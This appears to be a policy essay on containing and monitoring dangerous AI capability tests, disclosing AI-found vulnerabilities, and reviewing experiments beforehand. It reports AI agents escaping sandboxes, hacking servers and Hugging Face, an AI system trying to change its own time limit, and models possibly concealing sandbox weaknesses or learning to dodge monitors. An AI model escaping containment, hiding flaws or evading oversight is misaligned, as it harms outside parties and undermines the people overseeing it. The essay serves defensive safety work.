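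A written scope is also useful after an accident. The US agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Suppose an institute tells an agent to copy itself, and the agent copies itself onto a dental clinic's server. The staff could argue that the agent only followed instructions, unless the prompt had named the one machine on which a copy was allowed.

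### Watching the run as it happens

A review after the run may reveal an attack, but too late to prevent it. Anthropic admits that before July it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, and only after the runs, although it watched some high-risk tests live. It now asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. Monitoring has to account for the scope of the exercise, since the same command may be permitted against one computer and forbidden against another. In Anthropic's own tests, a program inspects the model's actions before they take effect and blocks attempts to escape.

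OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate with hindsight, and the system may still miss a different kind of incident.

The sources differ most over who should do the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems for it, because people cannot read so much material. Johnson reports that the US agencies caution against relying solely on AI monitors. Both concerns are valid, since an AI monitor can handle the volume but may believe a tested model that is wrong, as some of Anthropic's monitors did. Simple fixed rules can partly address this problem and let people concentrate on the alarms they raise. For example, a rule that raises an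 alarm whenever an agent contacts an unapproved address does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so a plausible argument cannot affect it.

Training runs also need monitoring. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's first message board grew out of training runs in May, weeks before the hacking test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since extended live monitoring to training.

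### Fixing stop rules and deciding who may restart

Testers should write their stop rules before the experiment starts, when nobody is waiting for the results. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to consider whether to stop a test that was already running, and they advised against it.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages them at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued despite such doubt.

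Together, the two limits could allow an hour to pass between the discovery and the pause. In Palisade's experiment with a chain of rented servers, the agents took over three machines in 161 minutes, about one every 54 minutes, so an hour might be enough for an agent to reach one more computer. The servers in that experiment were easy targets, but the example shows why an automatic stop is better where possible. Anthropic requires testers to end the run when the monitor finds a violation. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond.

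An automatic stop needs to cause little disruption, or people will switch it off. Ending one run out of 10,000 by mistake loses almost no work, so the threshold for stopping a single run can be low. Halting the whole series is much more disruptive, and testers might reserve it for a confirmed breach or for several alarms that seem to have the same cause. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given type or every test that uses a given kind of agent. These tools would have been useful in July, when the danger came from many agents working together.

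Anyone on duty should be able to halt a test, but only a few named people should be able to resume it. According to Johnson, the US agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. That makes sense for a restart, but a junior engineer who sees an agent attacking a hospital at three in the morning should not have to find an executive before halting the test. OpenAI has promised to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

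Those who approve a restart need to know that the cause of the incident is gone. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, its agents were back on the internet by the next day. The US agencies make verifying and strengthening containment a separate stage before agents resume work. AISI restarted more slowly, which was probably wiser. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests and worked on its security with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At the end of September, it was ready to resume most testing. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and some of the training environments were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

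The Australian guidance also calls for organisations to test their emergency shutdown, and the US agencies recommend drills. An untested shutdown may fail because it depends on a service that the agent has already crashed.

### Cleaning up and searching old records

An agent can leave behind accounts, files or messages that affect later runs, as happened at AISI. The US agencies recommend using infrastructure once and then discarding it, and searching for anything that would let an agent's work persist. Staff have to copy the records to a safe place before deleting a machine, or they may lose the evidence of what happened on it.

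Each new kind of failure is also a reason to search the records of earlier tests. Anthropic did this in July by running monitors over recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems, but it did find that models had exploited several wrong settings. The US agencies call an event like this a near-miss if it created a foreseeable risk of an incident, and they want organisations to set criteria for recognising one. Near-misses are far more common than serious accidents, so a team that records them can find a weak point before anyone gets hurt.

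No one knows how many cases are still undiscovered. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. OpenAI has begun to publish its findings monthly in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The US agencies also want organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

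### Whether the tested model should check its own sandbox

Anthropic requires that, before an evaluation, the tester have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. If the model succeeds, it must stop and report it. A person must supervise closely, the sandbox must have no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it.

The argument for this is that the model is about to spend hundreds or thousands of runs in that environment, and if it can find a way out, it is better that it does so while somebody is watching. Sandbox designers do miss ways out, and the Oxford and AISI benchmark had four that were unplanned. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to test its research environments.

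A model disposed to escape would have a reason to hide any weakness it found while inspecting its own containment. Even if the model reports everything it finds, a report of no weaknesses is weak evidence, because a short inspection can miss flaws that a long evaluation would expose. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of finding a certain flaw, 20 inspection runs would find it with a probability of only about 2%, while an evaluation of 10,000 runs would almost certainly find it. The testers would need about 3,000 inspection runs for a 95% chance of finding it before the evaluation. Anthropic therefore recommends doing this testing at length.

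The inspection also conflicts with Anthropic's advice about impossible tasks. If the sandbox is secure, the model cannot honestly complete the task, and it may go further than anyone intended in trying. The prompt should therefore make "I found nothing" an acceptable answer. Anthropic describes the second sandbox as ideal, but it should be compulsory for this step. NIST, NSA and CISA want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before use, but would allow AI systems to do so only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

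With those precautions, the practice is sound as long as testers don't relax any other check because no weakness was reported. If a weakness is reported, they can confirm it themselves and repair it.

### What a sealed and closely watched test loses

Each of these conditions makes the test less like the world in which people will use the model, which weakens some findings more than others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests establish lower bounds on ability, because a system that completes a task can certainly do that task. If Juniper starts a working copy of itself in a sealed sandbox, the closed connection does not weaken the finding. The paper also warns that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another, so the same success would not prove that Juniper could take over a well-defended server.

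The sandbox mainly makes negative results less reliable, because Juniper might have succeeded with tools that the sandbox lacked. In the earlier example, the test was worth $7.5 million because it had a 95% chance of revealing the ability if Juniper had it. Each percentage point below 95% reduces that value by $500,000. The test is therefore worth $5 million at 90% and nothing at 80%, because at 80% release after a negative result would on average do as much harm as good.

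Suppose that closing the internet connection lowers the chance from 95% to 90%, at a cost of $2.5 million. The earlier figures put the expected harm of 1,000 runs at about $1 million if one accident in a thousand becomes a disaster, and at about $10 million if one in a hundred does. Nobody knows which rate is correct. If those figures apply to the open test, and the sealed one harms nobody, the open test is worth its risk at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

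The institute can avoid part of this dilemma by running the sealed test first. If Juniper is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, the sealed test reveals the ability 45% of the time, and the institute then has its answer without connecting Juniper to the internet. It needs to consider a connection only if the result is negative. By then it will also have records of how Juniper behaves when stuck, which will be useful in making that decision.

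A model that knows it is being monitored may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may hide an ability. Better behaviour can ruin a test of how the model usually behaves, but it matters little in a test of what the model can do, as long as the model still tries hard. The risk is greater during training, where penalising a model for each alarm could teach it to continue the misconduct without triggering the alarm. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training environments to avoid creating this incentive.

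Testers do not have to tell the model that they are watching, but they should avoid telling it that nobody is, for the same reason that they should avoid false claims about the internet. They can monitor every run but mention the monitoring in only half of the prompts. Any difference in results between the two halves gives a rough measure of how much awareness of being watched affects the model's behavior. If the results are the same, the model may have assumed that somebody was watching even when the prompt did not mention it.

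A more basic criticism is that containment does not change the model itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found some good practical steps in OpenAI's plan but thought the company was wrong to regard the problem as mostly prosaic. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that containment and monitoring do not address why its models took dangerous actions. This is a reason to do more about training, as both companies say they are doing, but sandboxes must remain just as strict because testers will always have to examine some models whose faults nobody has yet found. If containment cannot keep up with the models, the remaining option is to slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, linked the pace of the company's development to work on securing its research environments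 and extending its monitoring.

### A university group with an open model

Most of these rules come from organisations with large security teams. Suppose five university researchers with one powerful server and a small grant want to study a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. They download an open model and plan 200 half-hour rounds. They do not need anyone's permission to use the model, so no company will ask them to follow its rules.

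A group that runs an open model on its own server has one advantage over a company's outside testers, because its experiment needs no connection to anybody else. The group can download the software and the coding tasks beforehand and then unplug the network cable. However, an open model has no provider who could cut off access if a copy got out. The group should therefore keep the weights on the server and run the agent in a virtual machine on a second, ordinary computer. A single cable between the two computers would carry only the text that goes to and from the model, so the agent could rewrite its scaffold without being able to read the weights. This setup requires buying a computer and perhaps a week of work.

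Checking the isolation before each session takes a few minutes, as does replaying a known solution to each task if the group chooses software faults that programmers have already repaired. Writing down the scope takes almost no time. In this experiment, the scope must list the files the agent may change. The monitor, logs, time limit and grading program must be on a machine the agent cannot alter. Otherwise the agent may change them, as Sakana's AI Scientist tried to do with its time limit.

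The group cannot afford round-the-clock staffing, but it doesn't need it if it runs the agent only when somebody is present. The 200 rounds take 100 hours, which is a little over four days if run continuously or 12.5 eight-hour working days, so this precaution lengthens the experiment by about a week and a half. A timer can stop the experiment unless a member of the group confirms every half-hour that all is well. This is an inexpensive version of the automatic stop that OpenAI is building.

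Reading the records will take longer. AISI's free tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. Simple rules can flag any attempt to open a network connection or change a forbidden file. The group could agree to stop at once if either happens, if the score suddenly jumps, or if there is a gap in the logs. Any of the five members should be able to halt the experiment. A student whose thesis depends on finishing it should not decide whether to restart. A colleague from outside the project would be a better choice.

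The group probably cannot afford outside auditors, or specialists to attack its sandbox for weeks. It can have its own model probe the sandbox for the price of the electricity, but a stronger model might find more weaknesses. The remaining risk seems acceptable for a sealed experiment with an open model of moderate ability, because an agent that escaped the virtual machine would still be on a computer with no network. An experiment on the live internet would need reliable live monitoring and people who could respond within minutes, and a group that cannot pay for them should keep its experiment offline.

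## Whether responsible disclosure carries over from computer security

After a dangerous test, researchers must decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. Computer security has an established custom for this called coordinated disclosure, which many people still call responsible disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells someone who can fix it, then publishes after the fix or after a deadline. This custom developed for fixable flaws, but capability tests also reveal problems that nobody can fix.

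### From private report to publication

Suppose Juniper, the imaginary model in the replication test, gets out of its sandbox through an unknown flaw in a widely used program. The institute privately sends the program's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw, along with the date on which it will publish. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix, known as a patch, and distributes it to users. The institute then publishes the details so that others can check whether they are protected and avoid the same mistake. If the deadline passes without a patch, the institute publishes anyway.

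The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero team gives software makers to fix the flaws it finds. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which began in 2021, the team published the details 30 days after a patch that met the deadline. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had only seven days to fix it. Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule on November 13 in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and it will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

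Disclosure deadlines settled an old dispute in computer security about when researchers should publish the flaws they find. Some people wanted researchers to stay silent for as long as the software's maker needed. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish everything immediately, because makers often ignored private reports and users had a right to know. Silence let makers delay while attackers might find the same flaw, but immediate publication gave attackers instructions before anyone had a patch. A deadline gives the maker time to prepare a patch but doesn't let it block publication.

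For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers choose when flaws were published. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch. One maker became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, though makers may also have become faster for reasons other than the deadline.

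### What has to be true for the custom to work

Coordinated disclosure rests on five premises:

1. Somebody identifiable can fix the flaw.
2. They can make and distribute the fix in a predictable time.
3. Other people would probably find the flaw soon.
4. Once a fix exists, publication helps defenders more than attackers.
5. A deadline makes the responsible party act.

The likelihood of rediscovery matters because, if nobody else would ever find the flaw, permanent silence would protect users better than any deadline.

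The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the more general idea of an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already available. Juniper's log of working commands is a data hazard, which a paper can remove by deleting the commands. The paper would still report that Juniper replicated, which was an idea hazard when no model had done it before and is closer to an attention hazard now that several groups have reported it.

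Information about a hazard may also help people protect themselves, so deciding whether to publish it means weighing both effects. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publication does less harm if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and more good if defenders can turn it into a countermeasure that works and spreads easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions because a patch is easy to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held for AI.

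The table checks the five premises against four kinds of finding that a capability test or a self-improvement experiment could produce.

| Premise | Software flaw that a tested model exploited | Safety weakness shared by many models | Proof that a model can replicate itself | Method for faster self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can fix it | Yes, the program's maker | Many developers, but nobody for copies already downloaded | Nobody can remove the ability from public weights | There is nothing to fix |
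| The fix takes a predictable time | Usually | No, and it is often partial | No | No |
| Others would find it soon | Increasingly likely | Likely | Very likely | Likely, but nobody knows when |
| Publication then favours defenders | Usually | Only where developers have applied the fix | For the result, yes; for the log, doubtful | Attackers and defenders are often the same people |
| A deadline makes the owner act | Usually | Some owners | Only to add safeguards | Yes, by using the method |

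### Software flaws and the strain of Project Glasswing

In July, OpenAI's agents got online through flaws in another company's software, and OpenAI followed the custom by notifying the maker. A flaw that a model discovers during a test is like any other software flaw, except that an agent may already have used it against outside parties, who would then need a warning at once.

AI has increased the number of reported flaws, though. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By May 22, according to Luta Security, a firm that specialises in handling such reports, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By November 2,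 Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

These figures somewhat overstate the backlog. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and some of those may be false alarms. Many of the other reports are recent. But Anthropic had nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those, so thousands of real flaws probably remain unreported.

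Critics count even fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to two ways of counting in Anthropic's records. The public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, but maintainers have released patches for 629, sometimes without replying to the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, though it still leaves seven out of eight reported flaws without a patch.

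A deadline can overcome a company's reluctance to fix a flaw, but it doesn't give volunteers more time. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams". KIberblick reports that curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has since October accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, with no private stage.

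Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter, mainly because other people now find the same flaws sooner. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has reported. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance is about 6%, which may be worth accepting to give the maker time to fix it. If the monthly chance is 20%, the chance over 90 days rises to about 49%, and secrecy mostly protects the maker from embarrassment. Cutting the embargo to 30 days reduces the risk to 20%, provided the maker can deliver a patch by then.

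Nobody has measured the monthly rate well, but it seems to be rising. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, though part of that jump may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches. In a 2026 case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before anyone had a patch ready, and attackers were using it within a day.

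Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason for cutting the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic also admits that it did not publish some serious flaws when their 90-day deadline passed, and gives their maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have been considerate, but a deadline influences other software makers only if the researcher has kept to earlier ones.

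Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, and AI has made this very fast. Silvanovich therefore treats releasing a patch as disclosing the flaw, and thinks an extra month of silence gives false reassurance. Anthropic will still normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich has the better argument about skilled attackers. The month might still help a little against less skilled ones, since full details would save them the small effort of having an AI model study the patch.

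### Weaknesses that many models share

Suppose an institute discovers a form of request that bypasses refusals in almost every model on the market. It could identify perhaps thirty developers who need to know. Each would have to retrain its model or add a filter, and neither is as reliable as a software patch. A filter that blocks one wording, for example, may miss another. Developers of models with public weights can release a safer version but cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

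Telling thirty developers in confidence is also risky. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the finding during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. Google Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the maker, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. The institute can't tell just one company when many share the weakness. It could tell a few large developers first to protect most users quickly, but smaller companies would learn about the problem last and might suspect favouritism.

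*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, a programme at each developer that accepts reports of many kinds of flaw and protects the people who submit them, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. The last proposal is the most useful for shared weaknesses, because a central coordinator could arrange a common disclosure date and keep a list of contacts. But a coordinator cannot make a partial fix complete, and it would add another place from which reports could leak.

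Computer security has some experience with flaws that have no single owner. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of design flaws in most modern processors, Google extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days. Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, also makes exceptions for flaws in a technical specification or in systems that are hard to update. When a pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to inform every maintainer before anything becomes public, which no fixed number of days can guarantee.

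### Two results in cryptography

In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography itself, where a flaw can affect everybody who uses a standard. The first important case, an attack on HAWK, was easy to handle. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, took 60 hours to find a better attack. The attack cut the expected work to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

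Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, with code that demonstrates it. Nobody lost any protection, because no product used HAWK. The purpose of the standards contest was to find such weaknesses before anyone relied on a scheme. Full publication was clearly right, but it offered little guidance on how to disclose a weakness in cryptography that people depend on. Anthropic raised that question at the end of its article and suggested that universities, governments and industry should answer it together.

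The question became urgent within months, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cover cryptography that can resist quantum computers.

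This case is harder than HAWK but easier than a finding with no remedy. Nobody owns the affected mathematics, but a replacement exists, and everyone who runs a website or a network can switch to it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans, but a regional hospital will probably need longer. A 90-day deadline would have given attackers the methods while most of the internet was still exposed. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

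Withholding the methods therefore seems right for now. The two companies give no date for publishing them, though they could tie publication to progress with the switch. Both found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too, even if the companies did not find the same ones. The announcement may encourage others by confirming that a search with a strong AI model can succeed, but the alternative was to ask the whole world to hurry the switch without giving a reason.

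Partial disclosure also caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm people down. A vague warning about something as important as encryption leaves people to guess how bad the problem is. Agreeing on the wording before the first announcement would have helped without revealing anything to attackers.

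### When there is no fix to wait for

If the institute proves that Juniper can replicate, it has discovered an ability. The developer can train Juniper to refuse such tasks and can monitor its use, but the skills Juniper needs to copy itself are largely those of a good system administrator, and customers want those skills. If Juniper's weights are public, like those of the models in the Fudan studies, the developer can't even monitor its use.

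The institute should still send private reports, but to different recipients. A server rental company could look for customers who suddenly install large models on machines they have just rented, and other institutes could strengthen their sandboxes. None of them can fully fix the problem the way a software maker can with a patch. A few weeks' notice would give them a useful start, but a longer delay would not make the details safe to publish.

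When a maker cannot or will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. In software, this encourages makers to take reports seriously, and a maker that declines to fix a flaw often considers it harmless. Applied to replication, the same rule would require publishing Juniper's log because nobody had a remedy for it. An AI institute that adopts coordinated disclosure should therefore leave out the automatic publication of details.

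The log's usefulness to an attacker depends on the experiment. If Juniper copied its files to a prepared machine with a known password, an attacker would learn almost nothing from the log. A record of Juniper taking over one stranger's computer after another would be more useful. Google Project Zero has long argued that publishing such material does little harm, because anyone skilled enough to turn a report into a working attack could usually find a flaw without it. That argument is weaker now that an attacker can give the report to an AI agent and have it do the skilled work.

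A log also becomes less useful as models improve. The Claude models in Palisade's experiments improved greatly within nine months without one. Withholding a log for a year may be enough to keep it from the people who would benefit most, and by then widely available models may be able to replicate without it. The result itself is worth publishing early. Several groups have already shown that replication is possible, so an attacker learns little from one more announcement, while defenders can use a new success rate to see how fast the ability is growing.

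Responsible disclosure is least suited to methods for faster self-improvement. Suppose the institute finds a way to make AI research go 20% faster, and developers would otherwise need 24 months to build systems that nobody yet knows how to supervise. If the institute publishes at once and everyone adopts the method, developers need only 20 months. If it waits three months, they do three months of work at the old speed and the remaining 21 months' worth in 17.5 months, for a total of 20.5. The embargo recovers half a month of the four that immediate publication would lose, whereas three months could be enough to fix a software flaw and remove the danger entirely.

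The roles in responsible disclosure also don't fit this research. A private report of a self-improvement method would go to an AI developer, whose natural response would be to start using it. The companies that might misuse the method are largely the same ones that would have to guard against the consequences. A publication deadline would only tell competitors how long they had to wait for it.

Not every improvement in AI is an information hazard. Researchers routinely publish faster training methods, which also make safety research cheaper. The difficult cases are methods that would let AI systems keep improving with much less human involvement. An institute could delay publishing such a method until a condition is met, rather than until a set date. For example, it could wait until developers can reliably monitor the systems that the method produces. But nobody has agreed on such a condition,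 and it might never be met.

Secrecy can also fail to slow the company best placed to use the discovery, because the developer that found the method can still apply it to its own models. Whether to use such a method therefore matters at least as much as whether to publish it. Keeping it secret denies it to competitors, which may reduce the overall danger, but also prevents outsiders from noticing how quickly the developer is advancing.

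### Alternatives to full publication

Publishing the result without the method is the simplest alternative, and computer security has tried a version of it. In July 2025, Google Project Zero announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would reveal which product was affected, who made it and when the disclosure deadline expired (Willis, 2025). Project Zero considers this safe because all complex software contains flaws, so knowing that one exists doesn't help anyone find it. The same reasoning applies to the eleventh demonstration of self-replication, but not to the first sign that a new approach to self-improvement works, because competitors would then know that searching for the method was worth the money.

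Readers also have to trust a result they cannot check. Anthropic's disclosure ledger partly solves this by listing hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. In practice, nobody can recover the file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. If the institute published a hash of Juniper's log on the day of the test, it could show the log to a reviewer a year later and prove that nobody had altered it since. The hash would not prove that the log was accurate. Outsiders also cannot rely on dates that come from the publisher's own records, as the commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger do.

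Staged release gives access to a few people first and to more people later. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned in September to release its Astra model widely but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This works for a model on the company's own computers because the company can withdraw access if something goes wrong. It works less well for knowledge, which can't be taken back once it is published. The institute could publish a summary now and the details later, but it would need a good reason to believe that the world had become safer in between.

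Vetted researchers could check a result that is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic already sorts users of its strongest hacking abilities into three tiers of access, which it created by merging Glasswing with an older verification programme (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). An institute could likewise give Juniper's log to two independent laboratories, let them repeat the test in their own sandboxes and publish whether they got the same result. That would be the best arrangement for most tests of replication. But each additional laboratory adds a risk of leaks and accidents, so two or three are probably better than ten.

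If the company that built the model selects the laboratories, it can pick friendly ones, and those may be reluctant to lose their access. The investigators who examined OpenAI's July incident admitted to a similar pressure. A public body or a group of universities would be a more convincing judge of who qualifies.

Governments can do things that no maintainer can, such as ordering their own agencies to switch to new cryptography. But they may also want to exploit flaws themselves. The United States has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to keep for its own hacking operations. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that this process has to change as AI produces many new flaws. An institute that reports a flaw only to a government may therefore be telling both a defender and a potential attacker. If it tells only one government, people in other countries may not learn of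 the flaw in time.

For software flaws, reporting to the maintainers first avoids much of this difficulty. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI finds, which lets maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. Neither cryptography nor replication has a maintainer with that authority. For findings in those areas, a government is a sensible early recipient, preferably with allied governments and some technical experts who have no interest in using the finding for attack.

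### The case against secrecy

If nobody can repeat a finding, outsiders have no way to discover an error in it. Anthropic's July results in cryptography show how much work checking can take. The attack on HAWK was easy to confirm because, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, anyone can run the code and see that it recovers keys. The model, Mythos, also took about a week to develop a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that this attack was correct. Publishing the paper let specialists look for mistakes that the company's researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, might have missed.

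Capability tests also need outside scrutiny. If an institute reports that Juniper replicated in eight of ten trials and publishes nothing else, readers can't tell whether Juniper had to find a machine or merely copied a folder. People could disagree over the Fudan experiments only because the researchers described their set-up. A careful report can usually give the test conditions, the number of attempts and the help the model received, while leaving out the commands. Some readers will want more, but those details are enough to judge most of what a success rate means.

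Secrecy also leaves companies to judge how dangerous their own findings are. A developer that declares a finding too dangerous to publish may be right, but it may also be advertising how powerful its model is, hiding a poor safety record or keeping a profitable method from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. VulnCheck wondered at first whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign, partly because Anthropic offered so little evidence at the launch. As KIberblick notes, VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has its own commercial reasons to be critical. But Anthropic later published its figures, so readers could compare the two accounts and see where each was misleading.

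Defenders may also lose more from secrecy than attackers do. Google Project Zero argues that attackers have the resources to study a patch in detail and most defenders don't, so withholding an explanation mainly keeps it from defenders. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite a related warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strong argument for continuing the research but a weaker one for publishing methods, because even a few months' delay could help while people switch to safer cryptography.

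These objections justify limiting secrecy more than ending it. An institute that withholds a method can announce that it has done so, explain why, and set a date, perhaps six months away, for someone outside the institute to decide whether the reason still holds. If nobody renews the restriction, the method becomes public. A reviewer deciding whether to keep a cryptographic flaw secret could check how many important systems had switched to a safe alternative. No such measure exists for a method of self-improvement, so the reviewer might renew the restriction repeatedly, and the written reasons would be the only protection against keeping the method secret merely because it is convenient.

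## Who should approve an experiment before it starts

The published accounts of the Fudan, Palisade and Oxford experiments do not mention anyone outside the research teams approving the work beforehand. In medicine and parts of biology, people who are not running an experiment routinely review it before it starts. Supporters of prior review usually defend it as a check on ambition or carelessness. It would be useful even if every researcher were careful and cared only about the common good, because many such people deciding separately can still produce a bad result.

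### How ten careful teams make one bad decision

Suppose ten teams could each run the same experiment, and that it would do more harm than good. Each team assesses it honestly and independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one team goes ahead, even though no team was reckless. Whether the experiment runs therefore depends on the judgment of the most optimistic team.

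Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and compared it to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In their model, each agent sees the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the total is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

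The 40% figure assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. But teams read the same papers and use the same sandbox software, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If all their mistakes were shared, the chance that any team went ahead would be only 5%, but all ten would then go ahead together. The average number of teams that run the experiment is 0.5 in either case. Shared mistakes therefore reduce the expected harm only if the first run does all the damage, as when someone publishes a dangerous method, and not if each run could harm a different dental clinic.

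The figure also depends on each team ignoring the others' restraint. A team that knows nine others could have run the experiment and chose not to has a reason to doubt its own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each agent should be. In one version of their model, an agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to 1 with four. But a team needs to know how many others could run the same experiment, and AI companies rarely announce the experiments they have decided against.

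A vote requires less guesswork. Suppose a panel of five decides on each of the ten proposals by majority, and each member has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving any given proposal. The panel then wrongly approves a given proposal about 0.12% of the time, and the chance that it wrongly approves at least one of the ten is about 1%. Shared blind spots would make the panel less reliable, which is a good reason to choose members with different backgrounds.

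Giving every member a veto would cause the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good experiment, vetoes would block 41% of good experiments, while a majority rule would block fewer than 1%.

The case for unilateral action is a good reason to leave most research alone, but it is less persuasive for an experiment that could damage a stranger's computer, because the stranger suffers if the researcher is wrong. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the world needs more unilateral action, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. But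 they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality so highly that little holds mavericks back.

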